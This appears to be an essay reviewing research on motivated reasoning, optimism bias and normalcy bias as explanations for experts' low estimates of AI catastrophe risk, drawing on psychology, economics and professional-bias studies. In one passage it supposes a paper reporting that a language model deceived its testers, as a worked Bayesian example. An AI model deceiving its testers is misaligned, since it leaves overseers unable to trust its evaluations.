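Garrett and Sharot replied that the reversal came from the choice of events, most of which were uncommon. If an event happens to 20 per cent of people and volunteers guess at random between 0 and 100, guesses that are too high will be off by 40 points on average, and guesses that are too low by only 10. If everyone then moves halfway to the right answer, the high guesses will move 20 points on average and the low ones 5. Garrett and Sharot simulated volunteers who guessed and corrected themselves at random. With the events that Shah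 and colleagues had used, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed false optimism about unpleasant events and false pessimism about pleasant ones. With a balanced list, only 5 per cent showed a difference, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Marks and Baines's figures for the real experiments fit this explanation. For pleasant events, the volunteers' first estimates were off by an average of 13.61 points when the news was bad and 7.33 when it was good. For unpleasant events, they were off by 8.30 points when the news was bad and 12.07 when it was good. People who corrected the same share of every error would have produced the reversal. This weakens Shah and colleagues' evidence but supports their broader warning, because a poorly balanced list of events can make people with no wishes look optimistic.

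Garrett and Sharot used everyday events over the coming month, such as an argument with a relative, for their own experiment. They asked 227 people which events had happened to them recently, built a balanced list from the answers, and tested 142 other people. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* gives comparable figures for healthy and depressed people. The table shows the average number of points people moved towards the true figure.

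| | Unpleasant events: good news / bad news | Pleasant events: good news / bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garrett and Sharot | 10.66 / 6.62 | 8.71 / 7.79 |
| *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people | 12.49 / 7.98 | 7.82 / 7.82 |
| The same study, depressed people | 10.50 / 11.34 | 8.75 / 10.26 |

For unpleasant events, healthy people in both studies changed their estimates by at least four points more after good news than after bad news. For pleasant events, the gap was less than one point in one study and zero in the other. A pure artefact would have produced pessimism about pleasant events, but healthy people showed no such pessimism and little optimism. The results for depressed people are also hard for the critics to explain, because an artefact of the scale should affect them too, unless they began with very different estimates, as they may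 well have done.

*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compares real people with simulated ones who follow Bayes' rule. The simulated people revised their beliefs more after bad news than after good news, while the real people did the opposite. So, at least in this study, the arithmetic of Bayesian updating would have hidden the real people's bias toward good news rather than creating it.

### Neutral events, and slow learners

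The critics' next test used events that people neither want nor fear, where optimism can't be the cause. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. They still found an apparent bias, and its size depended on the sample and the method of analysis.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, then ran their own study with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They found no difference between upward and downward news. They had not preregistered the study, which left them freer than Burton and colleagues to choose an analysis after seeing the data. They also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' four experiments, which had 500 people in all, and reported that the bias mostly disappeared after the first experiment. But when they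 combined the four, one measure showed a clear bias (p = 0.001) and the other three just missed the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07. These results are weak evidence that there was no bias, and they fit Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer depends on which analysis a researcher picks.

Some of the disagreement may come from the standard researchers use. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compares people with Bayes' rule and reports widespread "conservatism", meaning that they change their minds less than the evidence warrants. Conservatism could matter more than optimism for judgements about AI risk. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and then meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. She should move to about 9 per cent. If she treats the ratio as only about 3.2, the square root of 10, she will move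 to about 3 per cent. A worried colleague might think she was in denial, although she would have been just as slow to accept good news. Conservatism would also keep someone who started at 50 per cent from coming down as far as reassuring evidence warranted.

### Choosing not to look

In all these experiments the researchers gave people the information, but outside the laboratory people can avoid it. In 2009 Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi reported that Scandinavian investors checked their portfolios less often when the market was flat or falling than when it was rising. Sicherman and colleagues later found that logins to American retirement accounts fell by 9.5 per cent after the market went down.

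An investor can learn from the news that the market has fallen, so she avoids only finding out how much she has lost. Some investors also have reasons for the pattern other than avoidance, such as planning to sell when prices are high. A drop of 9.5 per cent also means that most people who would have looked still did.

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that is eventually fatal. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they have, yet few people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that people who had not taken the test were optimistic about their health and made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

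Declining the test can be reasonable, because there is no cure and a bad result could spoil the healthy years that remain. Planning as if the result were good is harder to defend, since a person with a 50 per cent chance of an early death should presumably plan for something in between. Oster and her colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which people benefit from hopeful beliefs, one of several formal accounts of why denial might be useful. But people were more likely to take the test as their risk rose, so a growing threat did not simply make them avoid it.

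AI researchers rarely face a choice like this. No test reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and a researcher who leaves a long paper on AI risk unread may just be busy. Information about AI risk is also less final than a genetic result, because developers can still change what they build. A researcher who believes the danger is real therefore has a practical reason to read about it, which a person at risk of Huntington's mostly lacks.

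### Frightening messages

Some people who warn about AI worry that a message can be too frightening to work. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of when this happens. In her model, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the threat is and whether it applies to her. If it frightens her, she then considers whether anything would help and whether she could do it. If she thinks she could do something that would help, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear by denying the threat or refusing to think about it.

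This would make denial likely for AI, because an ordinary listener can do very little about it. But most of the evidence on fear is more encouraging. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total, to compare frightening messages with milder ones or none. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61 per cent of the people who heard a frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, instead of 50 per cent. Messages worked better when they told people that they could do something, as Witte would expect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

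Some people may react badly to warnings even if the average person does not, and the meta-analysis drew heavily on health campaigns, which recommend actions such as getting vaccinated. Nobody can offer a comparable action against extinction. Still, anyone who claims that AI warnings push people into denial is predicting an effect that a very large body of research did not find. AI researchers also don't fit Witte's description of a helpless listener well, since they have more power over the danger than almost anyone else.

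### Numerate partisans

A well-known experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that experts are more prone to motivated reasoning, whereas they should be less prone if education made people better at judging evidence. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results for a skin cream. In one version, 223 patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The patients who did not use the cream did better, since 84 per cent of them improved, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it. But someone who noticed only that 223 was the largest number could conclude that the cream worked.

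People with better numerical skills were more likely to get this right. Kahan's team then presented the same numbers as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Liberals and conservatives tended to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and the gap between the two sides was widest among the most numerate. Kahan concluded that highly numerate people checked the arithmetic only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

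If skill made bias worse, that would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on experts, but large replications have weakened the evidence that it does. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Their result removes the best-known reason for thinking that skilled people are more biased than everyone else, and so for treating an AI expert's ability to argue well against the risk as a sign of motivated reasoning, though it does not prove that skilled people are unbiased. Experiments on working scientists and judges bear more directly on experts than the skin cream puzzle does.

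### Why prior beliefs look like motives

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on political reasoning could not have shown that motives caused people's responses, even if the results had replicated perfectly. Researchers can randomly assign the evidence people see, but not their political identity. Liberals and conservatives differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe, so either difference could explain why they respond differently to the same evidence.

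Suppose two AI researchers read a paper reporting that a language model deceived its testers. Both think a paper like this has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, in which case its result is right, and a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case it would report deception half the time whether or not the model was deceptive. Before reading it, the first researcher thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the model was deceptive, and the second thought there was a 20 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the first should now think the paper is 79 per cent likely to be sound, and the second should think it is 48 per cent likely.

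The two researchers now disagree about the paper's quality, and the sceptic thinks it is probably flawed. They can disagree in this way even if neither cares what the answer is. An observer who already believed in the danger could easily call the sceptic biased, and the sceptic could say the same about the other researcher.

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by assigning the motive at random, as the extraversion experiments did. Even then, the results can be explained without motivated reasoning. A student who already expects to succeed, and who learns that introverts succeed, has some reason to conclude that she is more introverted than she had thought. Researchers can also assign the prior beliefs. *Belief updating* describes an experiment that gave people starting probabilities from one in six to five in six and recorded how they revised them when money was at stake. People did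 not give more weight to good news than to bad. That may be because the experiment removed the differences in prior beliefs, or because people care less about a small sum of money than about their health or intelligence.

### Risks to oneself and risks to everyone

As of 2026, there is good evidence that frightening messages usually persuade people and that some people avoid information they expect to dislike, but weaker evidence about why they avoid it. Researchers have repeatedly found that healthy people respond more to good news than to bad news about their own risk of misfortune, but still dispute how much of this is due to motive. The claim that numerate people are more politically biased is poorly supported. More basic questions about motivated reasoning also remain open, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three of them.

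Most experiments on unwelcome news concern people's own prospects, such as their health or money, whereas an expert estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is judging a risk to everybody. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, tested whether this difference matters. People also seemed to respond more to good news when they revised their estimates of how common a misfortune was in the population, but their prior beliefs could account for this. The bias held up only for estimates of their own risk.

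This finding comes from the main defenders of the optimism bias, who had no obvious reason to want it. It is still imperfect evidence about how people judge extinction risk, because none of these experiments tested beliefs about a disaster that would harm everyone.

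## Models of denial, and of neglect without denial

Economists have built models of people who benefit from being hopeful, and psychologists have studied people who learn from short runs of experience. Both kinds of people may underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, so we can't tell from a low estimate alone which kind of person gave it. But the theories make different predictions about who will give low estimates and when.

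### The price of a false belief

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the idea that people feel the future in advance. Someone looking forward to a holiday already enjoys it a little, and someone dreading an operation already suffers. Hopeful beliefs therefore make life pleasanter now, but they also lead to worse decisions. The two economists suppose that people end up with whatever beliefs strike the best balance. In a simple version with two periods, those beliefs maximise

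well-being = ½ × (the outcome she expects) + ½ × (the outcome she really gets, on average)

Her belief determines the first half directly but affects the second half only through what she does. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people adopt false beliefs unconsciously, so she can't correct for hers.

Suppose a disaster would cost a person 100 units and has a true probability of 10 per cent. A householder can remove nine-tenths of the risk by spending 3 units on precautions. One AI researcher among thousands can remove only a thousandth of the risk through her own caution, at a cost of 0.005 units. Either would take the precaution if she knew the true probability. The table shows the loss each person expects, the loss she really faces and the average of the two, all including spending on precautions. A lower average is better for her.

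| Her belief | Householder: expected / real / average | Researcher: expected / real / average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (accurate) | 4 / 4 / 4 | 9.995 / 9.995 / 9.995 |
| 4% | 3.4 / 4 / 3.7 | 4 / 10 / 7 |
| 0% | 0 / 10 / 5 | 0 / 10 / 5 |

A belief of 4 per cent is the best of the three for the householder, because it comforts her but is still high enough to make her take precautions. If she denied the risk, she would stop taking them and be worse off. The researcher does best by denying the risk altogether, which makes her 0.005 units worse off in real terms but spares her almost 10 units of dread.

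When a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to save, a little optimism usually does more good than harm. The pleasure of optimism grows in proportion to the bias, but the harm at first grows with the square of the bias, so halving a small bias halves the pleasure and quarters the harm.

These models do not imply that experts are deluded in general. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and people who set published betting odds make very accurate predictions, and argue that people are more accurate when they have more to lose from a mistake. A researcher who says in a survey that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent will probably never lose anything by giving that answer. The head of a leading laboratory can do more about the risk than a junior engineer can, so a false belief would harm her more. On this reasoning, she should see the danger more clearly than her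 staff do, contrary to what people who accuse AI executives of denial tend to assume.

Taken literally, the model predicts that almost everybody will put the risk from AI at zero, because almost nobody can do much about it. Yet many people with no power over AI are frightened of it. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that other things may keep beliefs close to reality even when mistakes do no harm, and they suggest adding a penalty for large distortions. But if the penalty is large, the model predicts estimates that are only slightly too low. That would make it hard to explain why one researcher puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent.

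### What counts as a stake

In the model, experts' estimates of a risk fall as their personal stake rises if the stake makes the truth painful to believe, but not if it means they would be harmed by being wrong. The model is often misread as implying that estimates fall with any kind of stake. A researcher with shares in an AI company mostly has the first kind, because news of danger lowers the wealth she looks forward to and her private opinion has no effect on the share price.

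George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled a similar situation in 1982, which Brunnermeier and Parker discuss. In their model, people choose to work in a hazardous industry with accurate beliefs about its dangers. Once there, they play down the dangers because fear is unpleasant, and they may then fail to invest in safety technology.

People inside and outside the AI industry have different financial and career stakes in AI, but extinction would kill them all. If people deny the risk only because they fear death, both groups should give equally low estimates. A survey that found no difference between the groups would therefore count against denial motivated by money or career, but not against denial motivated by fear of death.

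Motivated beliefs can also be pessimistic. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical people trade a risky asset that has a 75 per cent chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of them buy it and think the chance is 82 per cent. The other 22 per cent bet against it and think the chance is 38 per cent. Everyone is optimistic about their own bet, and no one has an accurate belief. A campaigner who has staked her reputation on AI being dangerous is in some ways like the people who bet against the asset. But an investor can get rich from a crash, while the campaigner would die in the catastrophe she predicts, so she would gain only from smaller disasters that seemed to prove her right.

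### Denial that spreads

People who work together also affect how painful the truth is for each other. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models a group whose members each decide whether to put effort into a joint project. Each member receives

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, which can be negative, and α is the share of a member's fate that depends on her own effort. While she waits for the payoff, her utility is

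utility now = −(cost of effort) + (s + δ) × expected payoff

where δ is the ordinary weight she gives to the future and s is an extra weight for the pleasure or dread of thinking about it. Someone whose s is zero has nothing to gain from denial. Everyone receives the same news about θ. If the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop working, or put it out of her mind and carry on.

Suppose that θ is 2 if the project is sound and −2 if it is dangerous, that α is 0.2, and that the news is bad. If a member's colleagues accept the news, they stop, and she can accept it too and expect a payoff of zero. If they carry on, she will lose 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 whatever she does, and accepting the news means living with that prospect. Their denial makes the truth harder to bear, so she is more tempted to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion." If the project does some good even when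 the news is bad, her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm benefits her, which makes the truth easier to face.

The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, on the same evidence, when

(1 − q) × (θ if sound − θ if dangerous) < (1 − α) × (loss if dangerous)

where q is the probability, before the news, that the project is sound. If q is 0.7, the left side is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the condition holds. Even then, both outcomes are possible only if people care a moderate amount about hope. If effort costs 0.1, δ is 1 and forgetting bad news costs nothing, s has to be between about 0.21 and 0.25. Below that range the group faces the facts, and above it the group denies them.

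Bénabou therefore expects denial to be most common in organisations whose members have few ways to leave and depend heavily on one another's judgement. He also expects it in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually make money and occasionally end in disaster, and a company building advanced AI fits that description well. In a hierarchy, workers should tend to adopt their manager's realism or denial, because they can lose their jobs if the manager is overconfident, while an overconfident worker does the manager little harm. If Brunnermeier and Parker are right that influence makes people more accurate, this tendency to follow managers could help a laboratory.

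The model is hard to refute because it allows for both calm and worried laboratories. A stricter test would follow individuals over time. If the model is right, a new recruit's estimate of the risk should move towards her managers' estimates, especially if she would find it hard to leave. But her estimate might also move because her managers know more than she does. Bénabou excludes that possibility by giving everyone in his model the same information, which nobody can do in a real company.

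Hostility to dissenters would be further evidence of denial. In Bénabou's model, people who have suppressed bad news may refuse to listen to anyone who reminds them of it, although they would have been better off agreeing in advance to protect such a person. He gives this as a reason for organisations to protect whistle-blowers before there is any bad news to report.

### Bankers who bought at the peak

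Bénabou cites evidence from the American housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues found in 2012 that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. The managers were risking their own money, so they were probably not just repeating what their employers wanted to hear.

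According to Bénabou, another 2012 study, by Foote and colleagues, found that analysts at firms issuing these securities understood fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell. But they thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop nationwide. Some people who worry about AI similarly accuse researchers of understanding how bad a catastrophe would be but dismissing the chance of one.

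But the managers may have differed from the lawyers and analysts in other ways. People who already trusted the housing market may have been keener to work in it. The managers had also spent years watching prices rise, and even someone with no stake could have concluded from those years that prices don't fall. The property lawyers had seen the same rise, though, so experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

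### Learning from small samples

Doctors and parents can disagree about a vaccine because they have learned about its risks in different ways. This is the opening example of Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 will have seizures. Their doctor knows the figure too, but she has also vaccinated many children without seeing one. An event of probability p is absent from n independent trials with probability

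(1 − p)^n

If the doctor has vaccinated 1,000 children, there is a 93 per cent chance that none of them had a seizure.

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could click on each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by clicking. Over six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

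The students who clicked stopped after a median of only 15 draws, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students who clicked also neglected rare gains, which a wish for good outcomes would not explain. Just 20 per cent of them chose a 10 per cent chance of winning 32 points over a certain 3, compared with 48 per cent of those who had read the odds.

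The students also relied heavily on their most recent draws. Payoffs in the second half of their draws predicted 75 per cent of their choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. Since a rare event has seldom happened recently, Hertwig and colleagues point out that even someone who could state its probability correctly might underweight it in her decisions. The experiment measured choices, so it is stronger evidence about this underweighting than about the numbers experts give in surveys.

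Later studies found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 data sets and estimated an average difference of 9.7 percentage points on the simpler of their two measures. The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but it nearly disappeared when they chose between two gambles. People took a median of 20 draws, and in 36 per cent of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some of it remained even when people saw outcomes in almost exactly their true proportions.

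Which kind of choice AI resembles is debatable. Someone who thinks a pause in AI development would be safe is comparing a gamble with a sure thing, but someone who thinks a pause would let a reckless competitor take the lead is comparing two gambles. The experiments give less reason to expect neglect in the second case.

### Twenty-four successes

Learning from small samples comes close to a formal model of normalcy bias, since people who learn this way can mistake a short record of success for strong evidence of safety. If a machine fails once in every 100 uses, the chance of 24 uses in a row without a failure is

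0.99^24 ≈ 0.79

The space shuttles had flown 24 times before the launch that destroyed *Challenger*. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of failure, there was about a four in five chance that all 24 would succeed.

Such a record does rule out some failure rates. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with 24 successes at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance of seeing no failures equal to 5 per cent:

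(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

Twenty-four successes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 12 per cent, or roughly one in eight.

Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. A run of 24 successes is only 1.27 times as probable at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 as at a rate of 1 in 100. An engineer who thought these two rates equally likely before the run should be 56 per cent confident in the lower one after it. If she became 99 per cent confident, she would be underweighting the risk, whether or not she wanted to believe the machine was safe.

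Small samples lead most people to underestimate a rare risk, but lead some to overestimate it. Suppose that 1,000 engineers each watch a different run of 24 uses, again with a true failure rate of 1 in 100. About 786 of them see no failures and, going by the record alone, put the rate at zero. About 190 see one failure and put the rate at 4 per cent, which is four times too high. A few see more. The average of all their estimates is right, although most of the estimates are too low. Averaging doesn't correct AI researchers' estimates in this way, because they share one history. If that history contains no catastrophe, none of them has seen a failure that would raise the average.

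A longer record can be better evidence. About 3,000 trials without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and a popular AI model could complete that many conversations very quickly. But the trials have to resemble the case in question, and conversations with today's model may be poor evidence about a far more capable successor.

### Reading about a catastrophe

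Researchers know about AI catastrophe only from reading and argument, and people who read about a rare event tend to overweight it rather than neglect it. Under prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people choose as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are. According to *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016), researchers usually explain this as people paying too much attention to a rare outcome just because they know it can happen. If that applies to AI, we would expect experts who have read about human extinction to give it too much weight.

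The students in the experiments, however, read a probability they had no reason to doubt, while an AI researcher reads an argument with no agreed probability, perhaps by someone whose judgement she distrusts. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, distinguish how people learn about a risk from what they learn, which can be the true probability or only the frequency in a sample. What they learn determines how confident they can be that one choice is better than another. A published estimate of extinction risk is neither a known probability nor a sample frequency, so it is hard to predict how people will weigh it.

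Many AI researchers have read about catastrophe and have years of experience in which none occurred. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* cites a finding that adding a description to people's experience gives rare events more influence on their choices, but mainly when they have little experience. An essay about AI risk might therefore affect a student more than a veteran engineer, even if the engineer is not in denial. The difference in their reactions would not show whose view is closer to the truth.

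### Telling the explanations apart

The effects of financial stakes and experience are hard to separate, because a senior employee of an AI company is likely to have a lot of both. It would help to study people who have only one. A company's lawyers may own valuable shares but have little experience of training AI models, whereas a retired academic may have decades of experience and no shares. The lawyers should give lower risk estimates than the academic if financial motives lower people's estimates, and higher ones if uneventful experience does.

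Another test is to ask the same experts about a rare outcome that they would welcome, such as AI ending most disease within 20 years. The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model will buy a lottery ticket that loses money on average, because they enjoy imagining that they will win, but the students who learned by clicking in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues avoided long shots. So wishful experts should give a high probability to the end of disease and a low one to catastrophe, while experts who rely on uneventful experience should give low probabilities to both. Experts who overweight whatever they read about should give high probabilities to both. The test isn't conclusive, because an expert with good reasons to think that AI will be powerful and easy to control would give the same answers as a wishful one.

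Researchers could also pay experts for accuracy. Brunnermeier and Parker expect beliefs to improve when mistakes have worse consequences, but Wulff and colleagues found no evidence that financial incentives changed the gap between experience and description. The experiment would have to use smaller and earlier events than extinction, such as accidents involving AI systems. If payment raised experts' estimates of the risk of these accidents and made them more accurate, that would suggest the unpaid estimates had been partly wishful, although the experts could also have thought harder because they were paid.

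Finally, a person's financial stake can change overnight without any change in her experience. If an AI company's shares collapse for reasons unrelated to safety, its employees have less money to protect but have seen the same behavior from its models. If their estimates of catastrophic risk then rose, that would be evidence that a financial motive had kept them low. A rise after an employee chose to sell her shares would be weaker evidence, since she may have sold them because she was already worried.

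## Tests of bias in scientists and professionals

Training might protect people against bias, or it might only make them better at defending the conclusion they want. Studies of toxicologists, engineers, journal reviewers, NASA staff and judges suggest that training protects professionals on questions their profession has an agreed way of answering, but does much less when the evidence is ambiguous.

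### Toxicologists and their employers

The best-known evidence of an affiliation effect is a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology, published in 1992 by Nancy Kraus, Torbjorn Malmfors and Paul Slovic. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic of the same survey, reports that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. One question asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Of the industry toxicologists, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 48.9 per cent of academics and 52.7 per cent of government employees.

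The industry toxicologists were, if anything, slightly more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on human health, but not when a test found cancer.

In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada. In 1993 they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, and 150 replied. The table shows how many agreed with a general statement about animal tests and with the statement about cancer.

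| Employer | An animal's reaction reliably predicts a human's | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University | 71.7% | 58.3% | 13.4 points |
| Government | 68.4% | 56.4% | 12.0 points |
| Industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | 26.1 points |

Agreement fell in every group. An impartial toxicologist could reasonably accept the first statement but not the second, because a dose that gives a rat cancer may be far larger than any person will be exposed to. But agreement fell about twice as far in industry as elsewhere.

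Motivated reasoning could produce this result, but so could prior beliefs, if industry toxicologists already thought that most chemicals are harmless. Slovic and colleagues add that the two groups differed in experience as well as employer. The academics did more research and worked more with animals, while the industry toxicologists had more experience testing products and working with humans, and may have learned from it how often animal results fail to carry over to humans. Each group also had only 37 to 60 people, so the Canadian gap could be due to chance, although chance is less likely to explain a gap that appeared in both countries.

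The toxicologists' general outlook on risk also mattered, but only a little. Slovic and colleagues showed them a summary of four real experiments on rats and mice with an unnamed chemical. Those who gave high risk ratings to a list of 38 hazards, from nuclear power to street drugs, were more likely to judge that the chemical causes cancer in humans. The correlation was 0.19, so outlook accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in their answers. The toxicologists disagreed about the evidence for many other reasons, and only eight of them matched an official panel's reading of all four experiments.

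The Canadian public rated 36 of 38 hazards "high risk" more often than toxicologists did. Many members of the public thought that exposure to even a tiny amount of a carcinogen was dangerous, and the toxicologists were calmer on that point because they knew more. Experts' calm is therefore not enough to show that they are biased.

### Nuclear waste, seen from different fields

Experts who agree on the basic science can still disagree about a technology's risks. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, people in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. These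 differences were statistically significant, but even a small difference can be significant in a sample this large.

It is unclear which of these scientists were the experts. Physicists know more about how waste behaves in a container, while biologists know more about what radiation does to the body if the waste gets out. Someone who counted only the physicists as experts would conclude that experts were less worried than outsiders. The same thing can happen with AI if "expert" means someone who builds the systems, because people who study epidemics or wars know more about some of the ways the systems could do harm.

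### Who pays for the trial

There is much more data on how money influences research in medicine than in AI. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At that rate, if 50 in 100 independent studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 in 100 industry-funded studies would. The usual checklist of methodological flaws did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting the real treatment.

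The conclusions of industry-funded studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies did. Companies could get better results honestly by testing only their most promising drugs, but that doesn't readily explain the mismatch. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* found that the odds of a trial recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding. This is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 14.4. At that ratio, if one in six non-profit trials recommended the drug, about half of the for-profit trials would. Neither the size of the treatment effect nor the side effects seemed to account for the difference.

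Money affects what scientists publish, but it may not affect what they believe. A sponsor can choose which trials to run, edit the conclusions or employ people who know which conclusions it prefers. An AI company could likewise publish a reassuring safety report while the people who wrote it were privately worried. They would be in denial only if they had also reassured themselves, and a confidential survey is better evidence of what they believe than a published paper.

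### Judging a study by its result

Scientists also judge research more favourably when they like its result. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. He found that reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students and working scientists rated research reports as higher in quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed. The scientists were chosen from opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom roughly 74 (38 per cent) replied, and 131 sceptics,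 of whom roughly 39 (30 per cent) replied. A later experiment, *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, found a similar bias in people with a background in psychology when they rated an abstract about parapsychology.

Koehler's own Bayesian analysis suggested that the scientists' behaviour might be defensible, and he did not conclude that they were irrational. The same might be true of the two AI researchers who disagreed about the paper on deception. This kind of confirmation bias also can't explain why an expert's estimate of AI risk was low to begin with, because it only keeps the estimate close to where it started.

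### A mistake that gave the expected answer

Most of these studies can't separate what scientists want from what they expect. A recent experiment comes closer, because its participants had no reason to care which result they got. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) describes the experiment, run with the World Bank, which asked applicants for research jobs to analyse data from an imaginary trial of a teaching programme. The applicants first read about six real trials, all of which had found that similar programmes helped.

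As a trap, the data file used the number 99 to mark missing test scores. An accompanying document explained this, but an applicant who forgot to remove the 99s would treat them as real scores. The programme had no effect. For half of the applicants, the mistake would make the programme look helpful on the first of two questions and harmful on the second. For the other half, the order was reversed.

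Of the 1,036 applicants who took part, Ferman and Finamor focused on those who had shown they could run a basic regression. On the first question, 7.8 per cent of this group spotted the mistake when it produced the expected result, and about 1 percentage point more did when it produced the unexpected one, a difference far from statistically significant. Ferman and Finamor had planned only this comparison in advance. They later saw that the second question offered another, and when they combined the two, an unexpected result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or 18 per cent (p ≈ 0.05). The second comparison depends on very few people, since only about eight in one group and two in the other first noticed the mistake on that question.

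The evidence for a bias is weak, though the direction of the effect is plausible. Better programmers caught more mistakes overall, but the effect of an unexpected result was, if anything, larger among them.

The applicants wanted a job and had no particular wish for the teaching programme to succeed, so any bias came from expectation and was closer to normalcy bias than to denial. More than 90 per cent of them missed the mistake even when their result contradicted all six trials they had just read about. An AI researcher who gets a reassuring result from a safety test has less reason to look for a mistake than the applicants had.

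### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Political commitment gives researchers something closer to a motive for bias. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses an experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, analysed the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers first said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed.

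The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau reported that pro-immigration teams found more favourable effects than anti-immigration teams. After statistical adjustments, the gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd. Five choices, such as whether to count foreign-born residents or yearly arrivals, together explained about two-thirds of the gap. A researcher could have defended any of these choices, which makes this kind of bias hard for researchers to notice in their own work.

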